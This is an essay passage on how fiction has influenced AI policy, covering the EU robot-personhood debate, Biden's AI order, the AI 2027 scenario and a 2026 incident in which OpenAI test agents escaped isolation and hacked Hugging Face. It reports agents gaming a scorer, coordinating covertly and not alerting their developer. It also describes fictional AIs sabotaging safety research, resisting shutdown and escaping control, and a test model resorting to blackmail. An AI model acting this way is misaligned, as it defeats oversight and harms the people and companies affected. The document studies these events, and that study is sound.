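Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had already paid for a critical study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), which was completed in October. In it, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans urged lawmakers to resist "a legal personality based on science fiction". She argued that supporters of the idea had a fanciful picture of robots from novels and cinema. She also thought the draft had misread Asimov, who addressed his laws to robots rather than engineers and kept them vague because that made for better plots.

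In *Science Fiction and AI*, Anthony Rosborough, a researcher at the European University Institute, draws on the law professor Nicolas Petit to note that the laws go wrong in many of Asimov's stories, including "Runaround", which Parliament cites in its footnote. Parliament did understand that no engineer could simply install the laws in a robot, and it sensibly concluded that people must take responsibility, but it didn't need Asimov to reach that conclusion.

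In her legal argument against electronic persons, Nevejans compared them with companies, which are also legal persons but always have human beings acting on their behalf. If humans act for the robot too, she argued, its personhood is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If they don't, a machine without a will of its own would have to take part in legal life. She considered insurance and a compensation fund far better ways to pay victims.

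Someone who favoured electronic persons could accept the first half of the dilemma but deny that the result is useless. A company is also a legal fiction, and people find it useful largely because it limits its owners' losses. The dispute would then be about whether robot makers deserve the same protection, which has little to do with how anyone imagines robots.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that they called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", and said it rested on a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". Gizmodo Australia quotes their legal objection that a status modelled on human beings would give robots rights to dignity, pay and citizenship.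 Nevejans explains in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* that she wrote the letter herself. The letter therefore repeats the study's argument, though the signatures show that her view was widely shared.

The letter also accused Parliament of overestimating "even the most advanced robots", according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. That criticism was fair for the robots of 2018 but applies less well to today's software, since AI agents now carry out long tasks unsupervised and sometimes do things their developers didn't foresee.

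Fiction influenced the critics too. Nevejans, who wanted it kept out of the law, asked whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. The draft did contemplate payments for a robot's services, but legal personhood would not by itself entitle a robot to leave, just as it does not entitle a company to any. She also advised against the term "smart robot" because, she argued, tales like that of the Golem had taught Westerners to fear artificial creatures, whereas the Japanese had grown up with the friendly Astro Boy. According to a commentary from the University of Oxford (2017), her study used these cultural ideas to justify its approach.

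Citing Frankenstein seems mostly to have damaged the resolution's reputation. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), published in the legal trade press, asked "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator". Robohub's *Law abiding robots* (2016) had described the draft as "far more sedate" than the news coverage, but still called the Asimov paragraph eyebrow-raising.

A later critic, Siddharth Yadav of the Observer Research Foundation in India, thinks Parliament assumed that robots might become sentient. The adopted text doesn't support this, because it calls a robot's autonomy "purely technological". In *Science Fiction as the Blueprint*, Yadav also complains, with some justification, that Parliament conflated robots with AI. Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which fits a delivery robot much better than a chatbot.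 Less than six years later, ChatGPT made systems without bodies the main concern of AI policy. Centuries of stories about artificial people may have encouraged Parliament's focus on bodies, but the self-driving cars that Delvaux wanted to deal with first would have encouraged it too.

### What survived in the AI Act

*Recital 6* of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states that AI "should serve as a tool for people". In 2017, the European Parliament had argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be regarded as simple tools. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the first is about what AI should be and the second is about what robots were becoming. But the Act gives AI systems no legal status, and puts its duties on the people and organisations that supply or use them.

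The idea of electronic persons had disappeared well before then. In October 2020 Parliament itself proposed rules stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since revised its law on defective products to cover software, including AI, and manufacturers will be liable under the new rules from 9 December 2026. The revised law addresses the question Parliament asked in 2017 more directly than anything in the AI Act, which isn't mainly about compensation.

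The idea of human control did carry over. Parliament's 2017 model licence for designers called for "kill switches", and the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. (The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.) These provisions more likely come from industrial safety than from robot films, though off switches are common in those films. Factories had emergency stop buttons long before the films did, and European safety law already required them on machinery.

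### Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his AI order, the Associated Press published an account of how it came about. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film, Tom Cruise's team pursues a sentient AI called the Entity. "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI," Reed said, "before that movie, he saw plenty more to worry about."

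Reed said that Biden was already worried and that the film gave him more to worry about. He did not say in that remark that the film led to the order. His account is better evidence than the stories about Reagan and *WarGames*, because he was in the room and spoke on the record within months of the film's release. But it was not recorded on the night of the screening, and an aide promoting a long and technical order had good reason to offer reporters a story about a Tom Cruise film. Reagan had asked his top general whether *WarGames* could really happen, but neither Reed nor the reporters mention Biden asking anyone such a question.

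The same article lists other influences. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and his cabinet did so at two more. He questioned technology executives and campaigners, and in June, before the film reached cinemas, he told a group in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. He believed the government had acted too late on social media. Scientists showed him benefits, such as better models of extreme floods. Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing faked pictures of himself and his dog, and hearing software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien do draw a causal link here, reporting that the possibility of false images and sounds led the president to prioritise labels and watermarks on AI-generated material.

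Some commentators looked for a human influence instead. According to Naked Capitalism's *Biden's Weak and Patchy Executive Order "Regulating" AI* (2023), people were already disputing whether Reed or former president Barack Obama deserved credit for the order.

### Whether the order would have stopped the Entity

In the film's opening minutes, the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. It later manipulates digital information around the world and imitates a colleague's voice to mislead the hero. If the film shaped the order, the order should contain measures against a machine like this.

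| Provision of the order | Main danger it addresses | Use against the Entity |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most powerful models must give the government their safety test results | Dangerous abilities in new models | Some, if a company had built it |
| A federal agency writes standards for testing AI before release | Unsafe products | Some, if its makers had followed them |
| Guidance on labelling and watermarking | Fakes and scams | Very little, because a hostile AI would not label its own fakes |
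| Measures on privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers | Surveillance, discrimination, fraud, job losses | None |

The first row is the closest match. The order defined the most powerful models partly by what they might do, and one of its examples was a model that evades human control through deception, as the Entity does. But Omohundro's argument about self-preserving machines dates from 2008, before the film, and the order's other two examples, help with weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyberattacks, could involve a machine with no aims of its own. The reporting duty would not have covered the Entity, which began in the film as a secret government cyberweapon.

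The order was very broad. Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises* counts eight priorities and a role for almost every federal department. But *On the Executive Order*, an analysis on LessWrong, found "very little here in the way of concrete action" beyond a foundation for later measures. If a film had frightened Biden into acting, the order might have been expected to do more about rogue machines and less about consumer protection. The watermarking provision has the clearest link to something Biden saw, a fake picture of his dog.

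### How Reed's remark became a cause

GameSpot's *Mission Impossible* stayed close to Reed's words, saying in its headline that the film had "increased" Biden's worries. Other outlets went further. Two days after running the Associated Press article on 30 October, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order, citing the same quotation from Reed.

TheBlaze wrote that Biden himself had said the film "further inspired him to issue" the executive order, but the remark was Reed's and was about worry. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, reversed Reed's meaning, which was that Biden was already concerned before he saw the film. The columnist Taylor Millard suggested that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise".

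The Western Journal, a conservative site, complained that Biden was letting action films "dictate real-world policy". It also said that Reed had specifically mentioned the sinking of the submarine, but in the original article the reporters describe the sinking themselves to explain the plot.

Each version is only a little stronger than the one before, and most quote Reed's actual words, so a careful reader could have noticed the exaggeration. It gave entertainment sites a good headline and gave the order's opponents a way to ridicule the order.

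Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to review what agencies had done under it. The 2024 Republican platform, which did not mention the film, had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

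## AI 2027 and other written scenarios

JD Vance, who became vice president in January 2025, read AI 2027, a story about AI intended as a forecast. It is scenario fiction, an invented but plausible sequence of future events written mainly to inform decisions, unlike the film that added to Biden's worries about AI, which was made to entertain. Richard Clarke presented another such scenario, about an epidemic, to Clinton's officials in 1998.

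Readers expect a scenario writer to date the events, state the assumptions and give a mechanism for each step, whereas a screenwriter can leave out how and when a machine became dangerous. This detail lets an official ask which step to prevent, and the dates let readers check later whether the writer was wrong.

### How the authors made their forecast

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which five authors published online on 3 April 2025. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland had a strong record in forecasting competitions, Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote their drafts, and the others credit him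 with "the fun parts of the story".

AI 2027 was written a few months at a time, in chronological order, until it reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the scenario was written again from the start. It also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 based its forecast of the pace of progress partly on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every four months since 2024. At that rate, an AI that could manage 15-minute tasks in March 2025 would manage 16-hour tasks by March 2027, after six doublings. The scenario has AI completing tasks that take a skilled person years by then, so its forecast depended on the doublings getting faster. Forecasters still disagree strongly about that assumption.

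The date in the title was also harder to change than a number in a model. Lifland says in *50* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, that when they began writing, the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought superhuman AI was as likely as not to have arrived. His median had moved later by publication, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work. The published timeline forecasts therefore mainly explained the authors' reasoning and had little effect on the plot.

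### From automated research to loss of control

AI 2027 describes an intelligence explosion like the one I. J. Good proposed, but gives it dates. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one system, Agent-2, in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Research on better algorithms goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing time. But Agent-3 helps to build Agent-4, and by September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

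In AI 2027, the danger comes from training, much as it could with Turing's schoolmaster. OpenBrain mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few areas its graders can't tell an honest claim from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 develops its own aims, including continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It does most of its assigned work but secretly sabotages research that might expose it. It also plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

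Tests then show that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability for sabotage. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and the Chinese project is only two months behind. After someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

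The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and Agent-4's successors win the trust of the company and the government. American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, negotiate a sham treaty. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, a delay of a few months is enough for OpenBrain to switch to a safer design, which happens to work, and people stay in control. Lifland told Filan that the authors had tried to write a good ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't make the politics believable.

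The main threat in *AI 2027* is a company that automates its research, loses the ability to check the results and keeps going because it fears a rival. The scenario covers other dangers much more briefly. A cheaper model could help amateurs make a biological weapon, but *AI 2027* makes it extremely resistant to misuse. Job losses lead to protests, which the president calms with training programmes and unemployment insurance. Lifland also considers a slower takeoff plausible, but finds it harder to analyse and less urgent. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a research topic, but readers could easily assume that the scenario leaves out a slow takeoff because it is unlikely.

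AI 2027's race ending depicts human extinction, but Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50 percent, because keeping some alive would take very few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50 percent when they wrote the scene.

### Who read it, and what they did

*AI 2027* attracted more attention than its authors expected. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it as a way to "notice important questions". In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), published on 15 May, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo's forecast by asking when Skynet would be fully operational. Listeners therefore heard a reference to *The Terminator* before they heard about the scenario's actual subjects, which included research automation and training errors.

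In an interview published six days later, Vance told Douthat that he had read AI 2027, the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. His statement is good evidence that he read it, since he volunteered it on the record within seven weeks of the paper's publication. He is the most senior official known to have read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

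The interview is much weaker evidence that *AI 2027* changed Vance's mind. In February 2025, before the scenario came out, he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By May he was willing to discuss a pause, which may mean he was thinking more about loss of control. But Douthat raised the subject, and Vance answered with the same fear of China that leads the committee to continue in the scenario's race ending. A reader who already believes in the race can finish *AI 2027* more convinced that it must be won.

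The administration's next major statement, in July 2025, was an action plan titled "Winning the Race". It called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but researchers had wanted that for years, and nothing in the plan connects this passage to Kokotajlo's group. A draft from before April 2025 without the passage, or a memo in which Vance's office asked for it, would be far better evidence that the scenario influenced the plan. No law, order or budget is known to have come from the scenario.

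Lifland thinks many people now entering AI safety because of the scenario have a clearer threat model than they would have had otherwise. He is hardly a neutral judge, but he also has criticisms. He says he had hoped for more good alternative scenarios and that the title made people focus on the year.

### How the dates have held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the story's first months with what happened and puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the assessment and were among the story's authors, raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. A later update from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, gives a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on what one counts.

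| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on a software-repair benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earning $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October |
| American rivals 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
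| China merges its AI projects, starting in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

In the story, the final advance to superintelligence begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of that pace, it would begin after 28 months, in the summer of 2027. The scenario's most important claims therefore remain untested, and accurate predictions about the early months are weak evidence of whether a later system would be misaligned.

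The authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Critics then found faults in the timelines model, and the authors also corrected a graph they had drawn wrongly. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, moved from 2028 to 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update that year moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

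Predicting somewhat faster progress than occurred was an unusual mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected progress to be slower than it was.

The political predictions have done worse than the technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) points out that China's leading AI companies still compete with one another. Nardo sees the same pattern in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021, which correctly predicted chatbots that reason in written notes but wrongly expected the internet to split into ideological camps. This matters because the ending of *AI 2027* depends on politics. The committee keeps using Agent-4 largely because a centralised Chinese project, helped by a theft, is two months behind.

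### Why more detail makes a story less likely

*The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper by the political scientists Montgomery and Nelson (2020), criticised the growing use of fictional scenarios in planning for AI more than four years before *AI 2027* was published. Planners who can't estimate the probability of an event may ask instead whether it is possible and how bad it would be, which Montgomery and Nelson call "possibilistic" thinking. This can reveal dangers that planners had treated as impossible, but the question of likelihood remains, and readers answer it by judging how coherent the story is.

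The trouble is that detail makes a story hang together better while making it less probable. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

Each event added to a scenario multiplies its probability by a number no greater than 1, so adding events can never make the whole scenario more likely. Suppose a reader gives a 50 percent chance to AI research being automated within ten years. If that happens, she gives 60 percent to the resulting system being misaligned, then 60 percent to its makers continuing to use it, then 50 percent to its killing most people. She considers each step at least as likely as not, but the probability of all four is 9 percent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5). If she also gives a 10 percent chance to the killing taking place in 2030, with a biological weapon, after a sham treaty with China, the full story has a probability of 0.9 percent.

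People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although every case that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

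Montgomery and Nelson also warn that planners anchor on a single scenario, starting from it and adjusting too little. They cite a finding that 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Planning for such an attack encouraged leaders to keep missiles ready to fire immediately, which made an accidental war more likely. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share the same first two and a half years, so they only partly protect against anchoring.

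They still recommend using several scenarios, including dull ones, and drawing on experts. They also advise writers to change as little of the present as possible and to avoid assuming that humanity will "soon hit the 'singularity'". That advice would have ruled out *AI 2027*, whose technical forecasts have so far been better than most. When a technology is changing quickly, a strong sense of what is plausible can mislead planners, just as a vivid story can.

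### The forecasters' reply

Lifland accepts that a more detailed scenario is less likely to be true, but he told Filan that vaguer statements are less useful. The authors chose a level of detail and tried to make the story as plausible as possible at that level. They had to give Agent-4 a specific set of goals, for example, and he remembers giving the set they chose only about a 10 or 20 percent chance. What actually happens will also be full of details that would have looked unlikely beforehand.

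Leaving out unlikely events can make a scenario less realistic. Lifland imagines a 3 percent chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome for each month would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 52 percent (1 − 0.97²⁴). He thinks AI 2027 may include too few such events.

The details also give critics specific claims to test and dispute, which a warning that AI "may pose serious risks" does not. An outsider runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which gives each prediction its own page with the evidence for and against it and what would change the verdict.

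This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it doesn't establish how much to believe one. The reader in the example gave 9 percent to the general outcome and 0.9 percent to the version with the treaty and the weapon. If someone convinces her that this version is impossible, she should still give about 8 percent to the others. Likewise, she shouldn't raise her estimate of the general outcome because one version was well told, since that would be using the story as fictional evidence. AI 2027 gives its probabilities in side panels and supplements, where a reader absorbed in the plot may never look.

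### A takeover story in a book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the standard warning against fictional evidence, published a takeover story of his own in September 2025. It is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. In the story, an AI called Sable secretly escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour, and eventually it no longer needs them.

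Yudkowsky and Soares say plainly that events would not happen the way their Sable story describes. They consider the outcome easy to predict but the route hard, just as people can be sure that a chess champion will beat a beginner without knowing the moves. This answers the objection about detail, because their case doesn't depend on the particular steps Sable takes. But the chess comparison works only if the AI is already far more capable than people and is working against them, the two claims that most of their critics dispute.

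The two stories also suggest different precautions. Sable has to escape unnoticed, so a company could watch for copies leaving its computers. Agent-4 does not need to escape, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more authority. Network security would not stop it, but a rule that no AI may design its successor without independent checks might.

### The scenario that investors blamed for a bad day

A third scenario involves no misaligned AI. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a memo written as if in June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI that does its job well. The replaced workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI. Unemployment passes 10 percent and American shares fall 38 percent from their peak. Each company acts sensibly, but their combined decisions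 cause the harm. The firm called the memo a scenario, not a prediction.

American shares fell by about 1 percent the next day, and many news reports blamed the memo, but there were other explanations. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and he announced new ones over the weekend. IBM's shares fell by about 13 percent after Anthropic described how its AI could modernise the old programs that many IBM customers use. Software shares had also been falling for weeks because of fears about AI.

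The evidence is better for individual companies. The memo had named the delivery service DoorDash and the card company American Express among the businesses that AI agents would undercut, and shares in each fell by more than 6 percent. Tariffs can't easily explain why those two did so much worse than the market. The memo therefore probably moved some share prices, but its effect on the whole market is unclear.

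Investors did not have to believe the story to sell. If a company would lose 60 percent of its value in such a crisis, its shares would fall 6 percent if investors raised their estimate of the crisis's probability by just 10 percentage points. Some may have sold without changing their estimate at all, because they expected other people to sell.

### Scenarios about the reader's own life

Every reader of these scenarios gets the same story. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a personalised story has more effect, in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analyses. Participants described their circumstances, and an AI system wrote the opening of a story about them. They then continued the story while the system suggested phrases. In the first study, with 1,007 people, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the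 government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894, they wrote about living through a cyberattack on satellites.

The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an expert-written story on the same issue, or to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the personalised story's advantage over each alternative, in standard deviations.

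| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.54 means the average person who wrote a personal story was more supportive than about 71 percent of those who read the expert's. An advantage of 0.16 corresponds to 56 percent.

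The risk felt closer by almost the same amount in both studies, but only the satellite story changed policy views substantially. The researchers had expected a larger effect from that story because its subject is less polarising. They also changed the policy questions between the studies, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison with experts in the first study is also imperfect, because the experts' story was about a girl cured of cancer, not a delayed appointment.

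Neither experiment was about AI risk, and a danger can feel close without seeming probable. In the first study, the effect on policy views came almost entirely from people who knew little about science funding. If the same is true of AI, a personalised scenario would have more effect on a legislator new to the subject than on the specialists who advise her.

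## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the comparison with Skynet

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, in an environment that was meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was milder than the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which copies of an AI system secretly work against the company that made them. By the end of the month, the press was calling the event "Skynet Day", after the network in *The Terminator*.

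### How the event got its name

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and few people noticed. The company wrote that the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting", Scientific American reported. According to *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, a newsletter article from the following week, neither Hugging Face's main account nor its founders seem to have posted about it for several days, and two new AI models came out on 16 and 17 July.

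The news spread on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. The next day, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". On 23 July, the Associated Press's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) opened by describing it as the kind of development "once seen only in science fiction".

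The agency's story about Skynet followed on 26 July. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) described "Skynet Day" as "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026" but quoted nobody who used the phrase, so the article may have done more to spread it than to record it. The date is also odd, because the attack took place mainly on 11 and 12 July, OpenAI announced it on the 21st, and what happened on the 22nd was mainly news coverage.

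Kellman and Bahr compared the break-out to the velociraptors opening a door in *Jurassic Park* and to HAL reading the astronauts' lips. But they wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They also doubted that Cameron had meant *The Terminator* as a warning, since legend traces the film to a fever dream. They noted that American officials such as General Selva had already used the film's vocabulary to discuss real weapons.

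The story lost some of this caution as it spread. A Florida television station ran it under entertainment with a hedged headline, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*. In August the Tribune Chronicle (2026), an Ohio newspaper, reprinted it in the business section as simply "Skynet Day". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public database of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. Its entry, OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), wrongly attributes the attack to a single rogue system and misdates it to 22 July.

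### Skynet and the agents compared

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best public account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published it on 26 August after spending six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

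Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, so they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, grew out of their efforts to learn how the scorer worked and get around this check. Stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser motive. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer never checked how the agents got their answers.

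| | Skynet in the films | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One self-aware military network | About 1,200 communicating agents, about 700 of them in the attack |
| Apparent motive | Self-preservation | Learning how the scorer worked |
| Harm | Nuclear war, then the hunting of survivors | Unauthorised access to a company's systems |
| Human reaction | Operators quickly try to switch it off | Nobody notices for days |
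| Did the makers approve? | No | No |

Skynet and OpenAI's agents differ most in their motives. Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to its existence, whereas some of the agents gave up their own chances in order to help the others. Agents that thought they had already spoiled their results, or were close to the end of their runs, took part in risky experiments for the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Anthropic has described a model that resorted to blackmail in a test when it faced replacement, but METR's main findings about this attack don't include self-preservation.

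The 1,200 agents had some of the unity of a single machine like Skynet. They ran on a small number of models, mainly one unreleased OpenAI model, so many of them were in effect copies of the same system. One agent also acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. But unlike Skynet, the group had dissenters. One agent vetoed a plan to email a real person, and another judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Most of the agents in the test never joined. Chris Painter, METR's president, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000, which would mean that 7 percent took part in the attack. METR's own report says "tens of thousands", which would make the share smaller.

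The comparison with Skynet is accurate in some important ways. The agents did something their makers had not authorized, and they often knew it. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its work, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. In both cases, people had also made a risky choice beforehand. The military in the films gives Skynet control of its weapons, and OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

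Tuquero also asked computer scientists whether the agents had become conscious. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said that agents can go rogue for various reasons, "but sentience is not one of them", and called the debate a distraction from practical remedies. Stuart Russell compared the agents to a chess program that beats him, since both are programs pursuing their objectives. His comparison is closer to Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw" than to *The Terminator*, although the paw doesn't know that it is exceeding its instructions.

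"The Terrarium", a story posted on LessWrong, may be a closer match. In the forum's discussion of the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader pointed out that agents in the story also pressure others whose budgets are nearly used up to sacrifice themselves. Hardly any newspaper reader would recognise the title, so it could never have become shorthand for the event.

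METR's account has gaps that could change the comparison. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they would not have found attempts by agents to protect themselves in other weeks. They also did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. They could not question the main model, and they relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact what they published, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

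### What politicians said

Members of Congress responded before the term "Skynet Day" appeared. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 24 July members of both parties had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Skynet's operators also try to shut it down, but a switch would not have helped much in July because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to switch off. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after someone had notified the FBI (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

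The larger reaction came seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Republican leaders showed little urgency. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them.

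On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into what he called "AI models going rogue", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, then pressed for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts. The word "swarm" describes what METR found more accurately than the comparison with Skynet does.

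President Trump was the one who used an image from the films. *Truth Social posts* (RTL Today, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea of an AI takeover, with robots "marching into our Cities" to kill everyone. He named no film, but the image is much closer to *The Terminator* than to Coxon's warning or to agents without bodies. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he told a technology conference by telephone the same day that "the robots will not be taking over". He repeated the point about robots a week later, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

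Republicans were divided. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously (Raw Story, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*, 2026). Others suspected the companies of stirring up fear to make money (Raw Story, *'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop". Suspicion also came from the left. Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) argued that "mass panic" created bad conditions for making good policy and that existing laws were enough.

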